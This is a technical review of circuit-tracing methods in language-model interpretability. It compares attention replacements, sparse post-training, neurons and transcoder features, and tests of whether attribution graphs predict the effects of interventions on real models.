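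Replacing attention with Lorsa and MLPs with transcoders produces a model made entirely of sparse features, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, credited on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, calls a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the prompt about Dallas and Austin. Each attention step is its own node. Selecting one brings up the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs, so the user can see in the same graph what attention moved and why.

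Neither Neuronpedia page gives a measure of how accurately the Lorsa heads reproduce attention in this model. The omission matters because Kamath and colleagues rejected two designs that also put features on the attention path, after errors built up in the residual stream. A complete replacement model could have the same problem. One way to check would be to compare the share of influence from error nodes with and without Lorsa.

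### Training the model to attend to less

The last approach changes the model. In Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, the starting point is an ordinary trained transformer, and further training teaches it to use as few connections between tokens as possible. Each connection gets a gate G_ij, which is either 0 or 1, and the output of a head at position i becomes

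Σ_j G_ij × A_ij × v_j, where G_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j)

with A_ij the usual attention weight, v_j the value, and q_i · k_j the match between query and key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error below a target. If the error is under the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and if the error rises above it, the pressure eases.

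The method closed nearly all the gates. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, so a head reads fewer than one token per position on average, and its prediction error (cross-entropy) rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The sparse OLMo largely kept the original's performance on a selection of benchmarks.

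Circuits also became smaller. To explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a string, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

They then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 to see which heads carry the edges of an attribution graph. They measured a head's share of an edge by how much of the edge disappeared when they blocked the paths through that head. Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. A closed gate contributes exactly zero, so the calculation can skip it, which reduced the time for each graph from several hours to several minutes. This makes head loadings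 practical without giving up transcoders, at least in a small model.

In one example from Draye and colleagues, the model completes the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the link between the "large" features and the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. The queries of those five heads depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens, and their keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the antonym result in Haiku, but the agreement is loose, because the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues inhibited in Haiku were on the query side, not the key side.

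The extra training that produces the sparse version of GPT-2 changes the model's weights and can change how information moves through it. A circuit in the sparse model may therefore not exist in the original, even if both make nearly the same predictions. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to understand a particular deployed model, but it matters less to a developer who is willing to deploy the sparse version.

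Sparse gates also don't remove the competition between positions. The formula applies the softmax before the gate, so a token with a closed gate sends nothing but can still take attention weight away from one with an open gate. The evidence on attribution graphs comes only from GPT-2, because Draye and colleagues found it too expensive to train cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B.

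## Neurons or learned features as the units of the graph

The rules for tracing attribution through gates and attention apply whether the graph's nodes are neurons or learned features. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method could use MLP neurons in place of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and still give useful insights. They trained the CLT anyway because they found that it made circuits simpler and easier to interpret. Two studies from 2026 give reason to reconsider this choice. One found that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits of learned features, and the other found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons.

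### The case for learned features

If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, a graph of neurons needs many nodes to represent it, and each of those nodes also responds to other things. A learned dictionary can represent the concept with one node. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, are mostly sceptical of transcoders, but they found a good example. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the prompt activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron dedicated to "red". A transcoder for that layer has "red" features, which each combine two to four neurons. On the tokens where such a feature fires, a neuron's activations form a cluster separate from the activations for its unrelated uses.

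Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with neurons. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. A higher threshold leaves fewer active neurons but preserves less of the MLP's output, so they tried a range of thresholds. Both per-layer transcoders and CLTs improved substantially on the best trade-offs thresholded neurons could reach among reconstruction error, number of active units and performance on automated interpretability tests. For attribution graphs, they used the threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

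Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same weakness in Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the strongest neurons in each layer, without any correction, the error was larger than the variance of the MLP's output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

### The case for neurons

Neurons need no separate training, and together they produce the MLP's whole output, so a graph of neurons has no error nodes unless the researcher discards some neurons. Neurons also exist at every stage of a model's training, whereas using a dictionary to follow a circuit through training takes extra computation.

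Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues didn't test the simplest alternative, running the same tracing algorithm on neurons without removing any beforehand. Thresholding selects neurons by how strongly they fire, but a weakly active neuron can matter more than a strong one if its write vector points towards the answer. A single threshold may also suit some layers badly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the threshold needed to keep a fixed number of neurons in each layer of Qwen 3 grew about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a threshold that suits the late layers would remove almost everything from the early ones. They recommend keeping the strongest 64 or so neurons in each layer instead, and counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units.

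Earlier comparisons with learned features had also used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after projection back to the residual stream, instead of the hidden activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. If only one neuron matters for a task, the vector it writes will generally be nonzero in every coordinate, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands of nodes to represent that neuron's effect.

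### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of activations matters, using subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest of the benchmark's four sets of prompts are like "The parents", and the others add a second noun in a relative clause or prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the units with integrated gradients and evaluated circuits of increasing size. At similar scores, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

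RelP closed the remaining gap. Using its scores, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness in a model with 458,752 neurons at each token position. RelP also improved the circuits of output coordinates and residual stream coordinates, but it helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. Some of the SAEs' earlier advantage therefore came from an attribution rule that ranked neurons badly.

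The result also held when the researchers selected the circuit without paired prompts and when they ablated nodes to zero instead of to their average. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates and were competitive with SAEs. In the 2B model, using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 did not make their circuits noticeably smaller.

This is strong evidence against the claim that neuron circuits must be large, but the comparison is with SAEs, not transcoders. Subject-verb agreement may also be an easy case for neurons. Almost every English sentence depends on grammatical number, so neurons dedicated to it would be useful to a model.

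Many neurons in these circuits do look relevant. Arora and colleagues inspected a circuit of 500 nodes for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, a neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, most of the important neurons are in the final layers, and one of them fires before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. Another activates positively at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages. Both patterns involve plurality, since two people joined by "and" take a plural verb.

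### Edges between neurons

To compute the graph's edges, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and measured how much of the output's credit flows from one to another. For each pair, they multiplied the later neuron's credit by the share of its activation that the earlier neuron supplies. If the later neuron has a credit of 1.5 and an activation of 5, and the earlier neuron supplies 2 of that activation, the edge gets 2/5 × 1.5 = 0.6.

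They then kept only the strongest edges, dropped neurons left without connections, and measured how well the remaining circuit worked. RelP did best when it blocked the gradient at the MLPs in between, so that each edge measured a direct effect. With about 100,000 edges, faithfulness was above 0.8. Integrated gradients did worse, as did RelP without the block, which measures total effects.

Arora and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how sparse this circuit is. They describe its 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but put the number of candidates at up to 500,000, which would make it 20%. The 500,000 is probably right, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. Either way, the circuit has about 100 edges for every neuron they started with, and it recovers less of the behaviour than 200 neurons do with all their connections intact. So the evidence for sparsity in the neuron basis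 is much better for nodes than for edges.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known example of a hidden reasoning step in an attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a CLT to trace how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their graph had groups of features for the parts of the question, for Texas, for saying a capital, and for saying Austin.

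Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They attributed the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that supplied at least 0.5% of it. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every circuit and at many positions. This left 257 neurons. To label them, they used descriptions that another language model had written, and they picked out 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same groups that the CLT study had found:

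| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals, in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state" and its relatives; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "capital", in all four descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | for one neuron, words ending in "un" |

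They tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. They then steered a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. This switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

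The agreement with the CLT graph is impressive because both the model and the units were different. But the researchers knew which groups to look for and chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, so the agreement partly reflects their selection. The diagram's labels are also imprecise, since neither of the two "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas. CLT graphs have similar problems. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, and they choose not to measure how much of the answer their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

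The steering results are the stronger evidence, especially for the single neuron, which had a consistent effect across many questions. They are also evidence that the model identifies the state before the capital, since blocking one step leaves it with the result of the previous step.

### Describing neurons automatically

A circuit of 257 neurons is too large to read easily. Arora and colleagues name this as a main limitation and ask for principled ways to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions. Their arithmetic experiment shows how inaccurate a description can be. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose credit depended on the last digit of the answer. For each digit, they found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from the others with a score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, where 1 is perfect,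 0.5 is chance, and 0.1 is as informative as 0.9. One of these neurons matters almost exclusively when the answer ends in 7, but it is automatically described as responding to years such as 2017 or 1797 in texts about US presidents.

The description is right about where the neuron fires, but it doesn't explain what the neuron does in a sum. Some neurons for the tens digit had equally indirect descriptions. For example, the description of a neuron that is active when that digit is 6 mentioned Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s.

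The same four researchers have since built ADAG (*Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs*, 2026), a pipeline that automates circuit tracing end to end. They say it largely deals with the problems of grouping and description. If it does, neuron graphs would need less of the hand-picking that weakens the Dallas example.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that attribution graphs built from neurons and from transcoders for the same model often had matching nodes, with similar top-activating texts, effects on the output and connections. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its weights closely match those of a single neuron.

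A transcoder feature has one encoder vector, but a gated neuron reads the stream twice, so the match needs a single reading direction for the neuron. Write W_gate and W_up for the vectors behind the neuron's two readings, g and u. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, and the neuron's activation is close to g × u. Its gradient is then about

u × W_gate + g × W_up.

If g = 3 and u = 3, this is 3 × (W_up + W_gate). If u is −3 instead, it is 3 × (W_up − W_gate). Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for each sign of its activation. Their encoders are W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate, and their decoders are the neuron's write vector with a plus or a minus sign.

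A feature is called a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a match above 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

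Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For some of these, the table gives the share of dictionary features in the second half of the model that are neuron features, and the share of all feature activations that come from neuron features in each half.

| Model | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
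|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other features on average, so they make up a far larger share of activations than of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise the result by saying that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers, which is true of seven of the 13 transcoders at the threshold of 0.7. The shares are higher with a threshold of 0.6 and at a single layer two thirds of the way through the model, where they reach 83% for Gemma 3 27B.

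Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In eight of the nine transcoders tested this way, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. In the first third of the layers, they never made up more than a third of the nodes. Learned features therefore differ most from neurons in early layers, perhaps because early neurons are more polysemantic.

### The features that match no neuron

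Neurons could be enough for many purposes if the other transcoder features were products of the training process. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with the TopK rule. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, and they counted how many features appeared in both.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Both |
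|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the features that reappeared were neuron features. A dictionary about thirty times larger had only slightly more than twice as many features that reappeared. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each sign counts separately, so a million features yielded about as many stable units as the model already had.

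Features that matched no neuron also tended to stay close to their random initial directions. After training, their encoders had a median similarity of 0.48 with those directions, compared with almost zero for neuron features. Many of these unmatched features may be directions that happened to reduce the error without ever becoming specific.

With JumpReLU transcoders, by contrast, about 67,000 of 262,000 features reappeared in the second run, while only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore matched no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain this group. In the one JumpReLU run for which they saved the initial weights, most of the active features had also moved away from their starting directions. So their claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the model is much better supported for TopK transcoders than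 for JumpReLU ones.

A third test compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes from its input to its output, with the MLP's at each token. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian of a JumpReLU transcoder from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The transcoder's neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and the remaining features only about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, an equal number of the strongest neurons had a cosine similarity with the MLP 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the whole transcoder's.

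This test favours neurons by construction, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term for each neuron. It also covers only tiny changes, so a feature with a poor Jacobian match might still be useful for predicting what happens when we remove it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with encoders initialized to the neurons' directions. This raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, and the transcoders reached the same error sooner. Very different dictionaries can evidently satisfy the training objective, so low error alone doesn't show which one is closest to the model's own computation.

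Training may not recover all of a model's neurons even when the architecture matches the original. In another experiment, a gated MLP was trained to imitate one of Gemma 3 4B's MLPs with the same design and width, and only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy. A neuron without a matching transcoder feature may therefore still be a real unit that training failed to recover.

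### Where neurons win and where transcoders win

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the better choice of unit can depend on whether it is judged by reconstruction error or by KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They kept only the strongest neurons in each layer and passed the result through one trained matrix per layer. With this small correction, neurons had a lower divergence than transcoders in every model they tried, but a substantially higher reconstruction error. Adding more trained parts reduced the error but not the divergence, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to the model's predictions.

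For Gemma 3 4B, the correction has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,000 features. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained it partly to reduce the divergence, and they compared it with transcoders that had no such correction. Researchers who replicated circuit tracing had also lowered the divergence of per-layer transcoders with further training, so a fair comparison would train both this way.

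Whether neurons or transcoder features detect a concept better depends on how common the concept is. In 113 classification tasks, such as detecting a sentiment or a language, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested. Transcoder features did better on a set of 1,500 word pairs such as "social security". Neurons still separated texts with and without a pair fairly well, but they activated most strongly on other text. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for neurons.

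The transcoder's advantage on word pairs depends on how researchers train it. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with a special training objective found the right pair in 21.7% of cases, an ordinary TopK transcoder in 2.6%, and neurons in 0.6%. A transcoder may also have a feature for a rare word pair only because its dictionary had room for one, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such concepts as units.

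Transcoders from Gemma Scope also had higher replacement scores than the strongest neurons when each method used 10 to 100 units per token, but TopK transcoders did not. The score counts discarded neurons as error nodes, so a graph that kept all neurons would score 1 but would be too large to read. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, the activation function that also produced the large group of stable features without matching neurons. These features may carry the influence that the strongest neurons miss, which would connect the two results.

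How interpretable a unit seems depends on which of its activations one looks at. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons than with features when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

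Researchers can still use neuron graphs to find units that control behaviour. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced a graph from an internal direction for this distress, and Claude Haiku 4.5 selected 41 relevant neurons. Multiplying these neurons' output vectors by −4 reduced the share of highly distressed conversations from 66% to 31%, while scores on the TruthfulQA and MMLU benchmarks stayed the same.

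An arithmetic example is less clear. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing all of them lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 features that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artifacts of training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone.

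### Models with more neurons

Neurons may compare more favorably with learned features in mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open models. Each MLP layer in these models contains many small MLPs, called experts, and so has many more neurons. A router selects a few experts for each token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for it would have 262,144 features, or about two per neuron, one for each sign of its activation.

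When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on a layer of this model, only 25.6% of the neurons had a matching feature. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as neurons, and in practice this rules out transcoders for such models. The experts' neurons may also be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the neurons chosen from the experts matched the right word pair in 20.1% of cases, close to the rate for the better Qwen transcoder. These are early experiments on a few layers and prompts, and they don't show that neurons in large mixture-of-experts models are easy to interpret in general.

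### What the two sides agree on, and a test that would separate them

Proponents of neurons and of learned features now both accept that strong neuron activations are often interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret as their activations rise, so they could choose an activation threshold at which neurons were as interpretable as their dictionary features. Both sides also accept that either kind of graph has too many nodes to read without grouping them. Shabalin and Piotrowski think that transcoders can untangle polysemantic neurons, as in the example of "red".

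They disagree about whether the transcoder features that match no neuron describe steps in the model's computation. The results above don't settle this. Arora and colleagues removed whole circuits of neurons but compared them only with SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared slopes and did not test whether transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions, a limitation they acknowledge.

A decisive test would build graphs for the same prompts from neurons, per-layer transcoders and CLTs, with the same number of nodes in each. Researchers would then change a unit in the original model and check which graph had predicted the effects on later units and on the output. They would repeat the test after deleting from the transcoder graphs all features that match no neuron. If the predictions were just as good, there would be little reason to train transcoders for this purpose. If they became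 worse, particularly in early layers or for rare concepts, the deleted features would represent something that no single neuron does.

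## Whether the graph predicts what happens when the model is changed

An attribution graph built from transcoders matches the model exactly on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. But a match on one input is weak evidence about causes. Suppose a model outputs 6 when its two inputs are 2 and 1. A linear map with weights (3, 0) gives 6, and so do maps with weights (2, 2) and (1, 4). If we set the second input to 0, the three maps predict that the output will fall by 0, 2 and 4. We have to change the input and run the model to find out which map is right, if any.

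Ameisen and colleagues ask whether the local replacement model and the original respond in the same way to the same perturbation, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. They liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's value and slope at its starting point, while the error nodes guarantee only that the value matches. The slopes can be quite wrong. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's.

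### How a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes what a model's activations contain, so a poor choice of features makes them harder to read but is less likely to mislead. A transcoder describes how an MLP computes its output, and different procedures can give the same output, as different sorting algorithms do. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated the problem with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It has two neurons for each input x_i, one for positive values and one for negative values:

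y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

In the training data, each input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the features ReLU(x_i) and ReLU(−x_i), so it has the right mechanism.

Olah then replaced some of the training examples with copies of one fixed input p, which has a 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. With p as 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on p and writes p:

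y += p × ReLU(λ p · x − b).

The original network handles the three inputs separately and does nothing special for p, so the transcoder has memorised an example that the network did not. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because the correct mechanism needs three active features on p and memorising p needs only one. In Olah's experiments, whether such features appeared depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

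The error shows up when the input changes slightly. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, and it writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.8, the network outputs (0.8, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 0.8 and it writes (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), assuming the other features stay off, as they do on p. A graph that used this feature would connect all three inputs to all three outputs, although the network connects each input to just one.

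Olah's proposed repair is to add a term to the training loss that compares the slopes of the two networks:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

where J is the Jacobian. At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three inputs has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The memorised feature's Jacobian has 1 in all nine places, so the two differ in six entries and the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive in a real model. Olah instead multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average.

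In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three inputs of p remained slightly off. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and lists ways the repair could fail. A transcoder could satisfy the new term with features that have large weights and a very negative bias. Such features have steep slopes but hardly ever contribute to the output. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian has one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons represent, which a good transcoder should ignore. Some of the gap that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured could therefore come from superposition rather than a wrong mechanism.

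A transcoder feature that memorises a passage can be correct, because language models probably do memorise some text and a transcoder should have features for that text. We can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Shortcuts across layers

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can't differ much from the model's own computation. It imitates one MLP at a time, starts from the model's true activations, and has only one nonlinear step in which to compute something different. This limit is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because a feature in layer 1 can write directly to the output of the MLP in layer 5, skipping the steps in between.

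*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports this failure in a toy model that computes a true-or-false function with a known circuit. The CLT replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, which reproduced the model's behaviour but not its intermediate steps. Suppose a model must decide whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Layer 1 makes the two comparisons, and layer 2 combines them. The answer is "true" for only 4 of the 16 possible inputs, so a CLT can use four layer-1 features, one for each of these inputs, to write the final answer without any layer-2 features. Its output is correct on all 16 inputs, but if we stop the results of the two comparisons from reaching layer 2, the model fails, while the CLT's graph predicts no change.

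The CLT's sparsity penalty favors such shortcuts because it depends on the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated. With λ and c both set to 1, seven features in seven layers, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, have a total penalty of 7 × tanh(1) = 5.33. One feature with the same activation and seven decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of tanh(√7) = 0.99. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the model merely repeated one piece of information in seven layers, which the single feature summarizes fairly, or processed it along the way.

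For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph has a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other, and the CLT graph has none. If the loop is real, suppressing the Denmark feature in a middle layer should weaken the Copenhagen signal in later layers. If the CLT graph is right, the signal should stay the same, because layer 1 has already supplied it. Someone would need to run this intervention on the original model to find out whether the loop is real or an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

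Researchers can also look for wrong mechanisms by using a CLT on a behaviour they already partly understand. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small predicts a two-digit year later than 11. Earlier research had traced this to a few MLP neurons that promote years after the start year and suppress years before it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small to see whether it would recover the same mechanism. The team traced the 1711 prompt, picked the most influential features, and measured which end years each one promotes for every possible start year.

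The features were relevant to the task but did not all work like the neurons. The top feature behind the answer "18" promotes large numbers regardless of the start year, so it would favour "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. The CLT may have split one general comparison into many special cases. However, Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt and examined each one separately, and many features together may behave like the neurons.

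### Perturbing the original model

The toy examples show that graphs can be wrong, so researchers have tested them in real models. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs predicted for features with the effects of ablating those features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0. This is good enough to find promising features, but many will be out of order.

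Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity differ by about 0.63 times their length, so the mismatch is already substantial after one layer. The errors compound over later layers, and the researchers suspect that frozen normalisation denominators are part of the reason.

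The vector (3, 4) from the earlier example shows how freezing the divisors could cause errors. If we delete the 4, the divisor falls from 3.54 to 2.12 and the first number after normalisation rises from 0.85 to 1.41. With the divisor frozen, it stays at 0.85. Deleting a typical feature changes the divisor much less, because the feature makes up only a small part of the residual stream, but large interventions could change it a lot.

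The error nodes may add to the drift, because the local replacement model also holds them constant. Suppose an MLP outputs 2.0 and the transcoder reproduces 1.7 of it, leaving an error of 0.3. If a perturbation halves both outputs, the true error becomes 0.15, but the local model still adds 0.3. It therefore passes 1.15 to later layers instead of 1.0.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a related test on FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model processes the words of the prompt and the patches of the image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The team trained transcoders for both streams in 16 layers. Because a picture has no single logit to explain, they built graphs that explain the input to a single feature, such as one for a cat's eyes.

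One test used the 30 features with the most influence on other features in each of 86 graphs. Each feature was ablated in the original model, and the resulting change in the inputs of the other 29 was measured, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. The size of each change was then compared with the influence that the graph predicted along all paths. The ablations weren't run in the local replacement model because that model agrees with the graph by construction.

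| Graphs that end at | Number | Rank correlation, mean (range) | Linear correlation, mean | Input explained by features | Input left in error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an image feature | 51 | 0.68 (0.35–0.90) | 0.77 | 46% | 30% |
| a text feature | 35 | 0.55 (0.32–0.73) | 0.74 | 84% | 3.5% |

The result for image features is close to the 0.72 for language models, though the two tests are not identical. The linear correlations are higher because a few pairs with large effects dominate them, and the graphs predicted those pairs well. Pairs with the same small or medium predicted influence could have actual effects that differed tenfold or more. The test also compares only absolute sizes, so it doesn't check whether the graph correctly predicted an increase or a decrease. The 86 graphs came from the team's own case studies, not from a random sample.

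Error nodes account for almost none of the influence in graphs for text features (last two columns), yet these graphs predicted the effects of ablations less well than graphs for image features did. A graph with high completeness and replacement scores, which measure how little of its influence comes from error nodes, may therefore still have the wrong connections. These scores can't replace testing the graph with an intervention.

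### Longer conversations

Graphs of long conversations are hard to build because the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train an SAE on the residual stream averaged over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant), so each feature has one node per turn instead of one per token. They estimate that a 10-turn conversation with 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers, compared with about 128,000 for ordinary SAEs.

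They tested the edges of such graphs in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using 100 conversations of each of three lengths (two, four and six turns). For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in every graph, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn and measured how the target feature's input changed. They did this with turn-averaged SAEs, ordinary SAEs, and a nested design that learns both kinds of feature, for 36,000 interventions in total.

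Edge weights and measured changes had the same sign in nearly 100% of cases, and in at least 95% for every graph. The correlations between edge weights and effects were weaker, especially for turn-averaged features, and fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute the decline to effects that a linear approximation leaves out, which accumulate over long sequences.

The design of the test may also lower the correlations. An edge weight is the source feature's activation times a slope, averaged over the tokens in its turn. The intervention adds the same vector at every token, regardless of the activation. If two edges have the same slope but their source features have activations of 2 and 6, the edge weights differ by a factor of three, while the measured effects are the same. The total added vector is also larger for longer source turns, and turn lengths have more chances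 to vary in conversations with more turns. So even a perfectly linear model would not give a correlation of 1, and some of the decline in longer conversations may not be due to nonlinearity.

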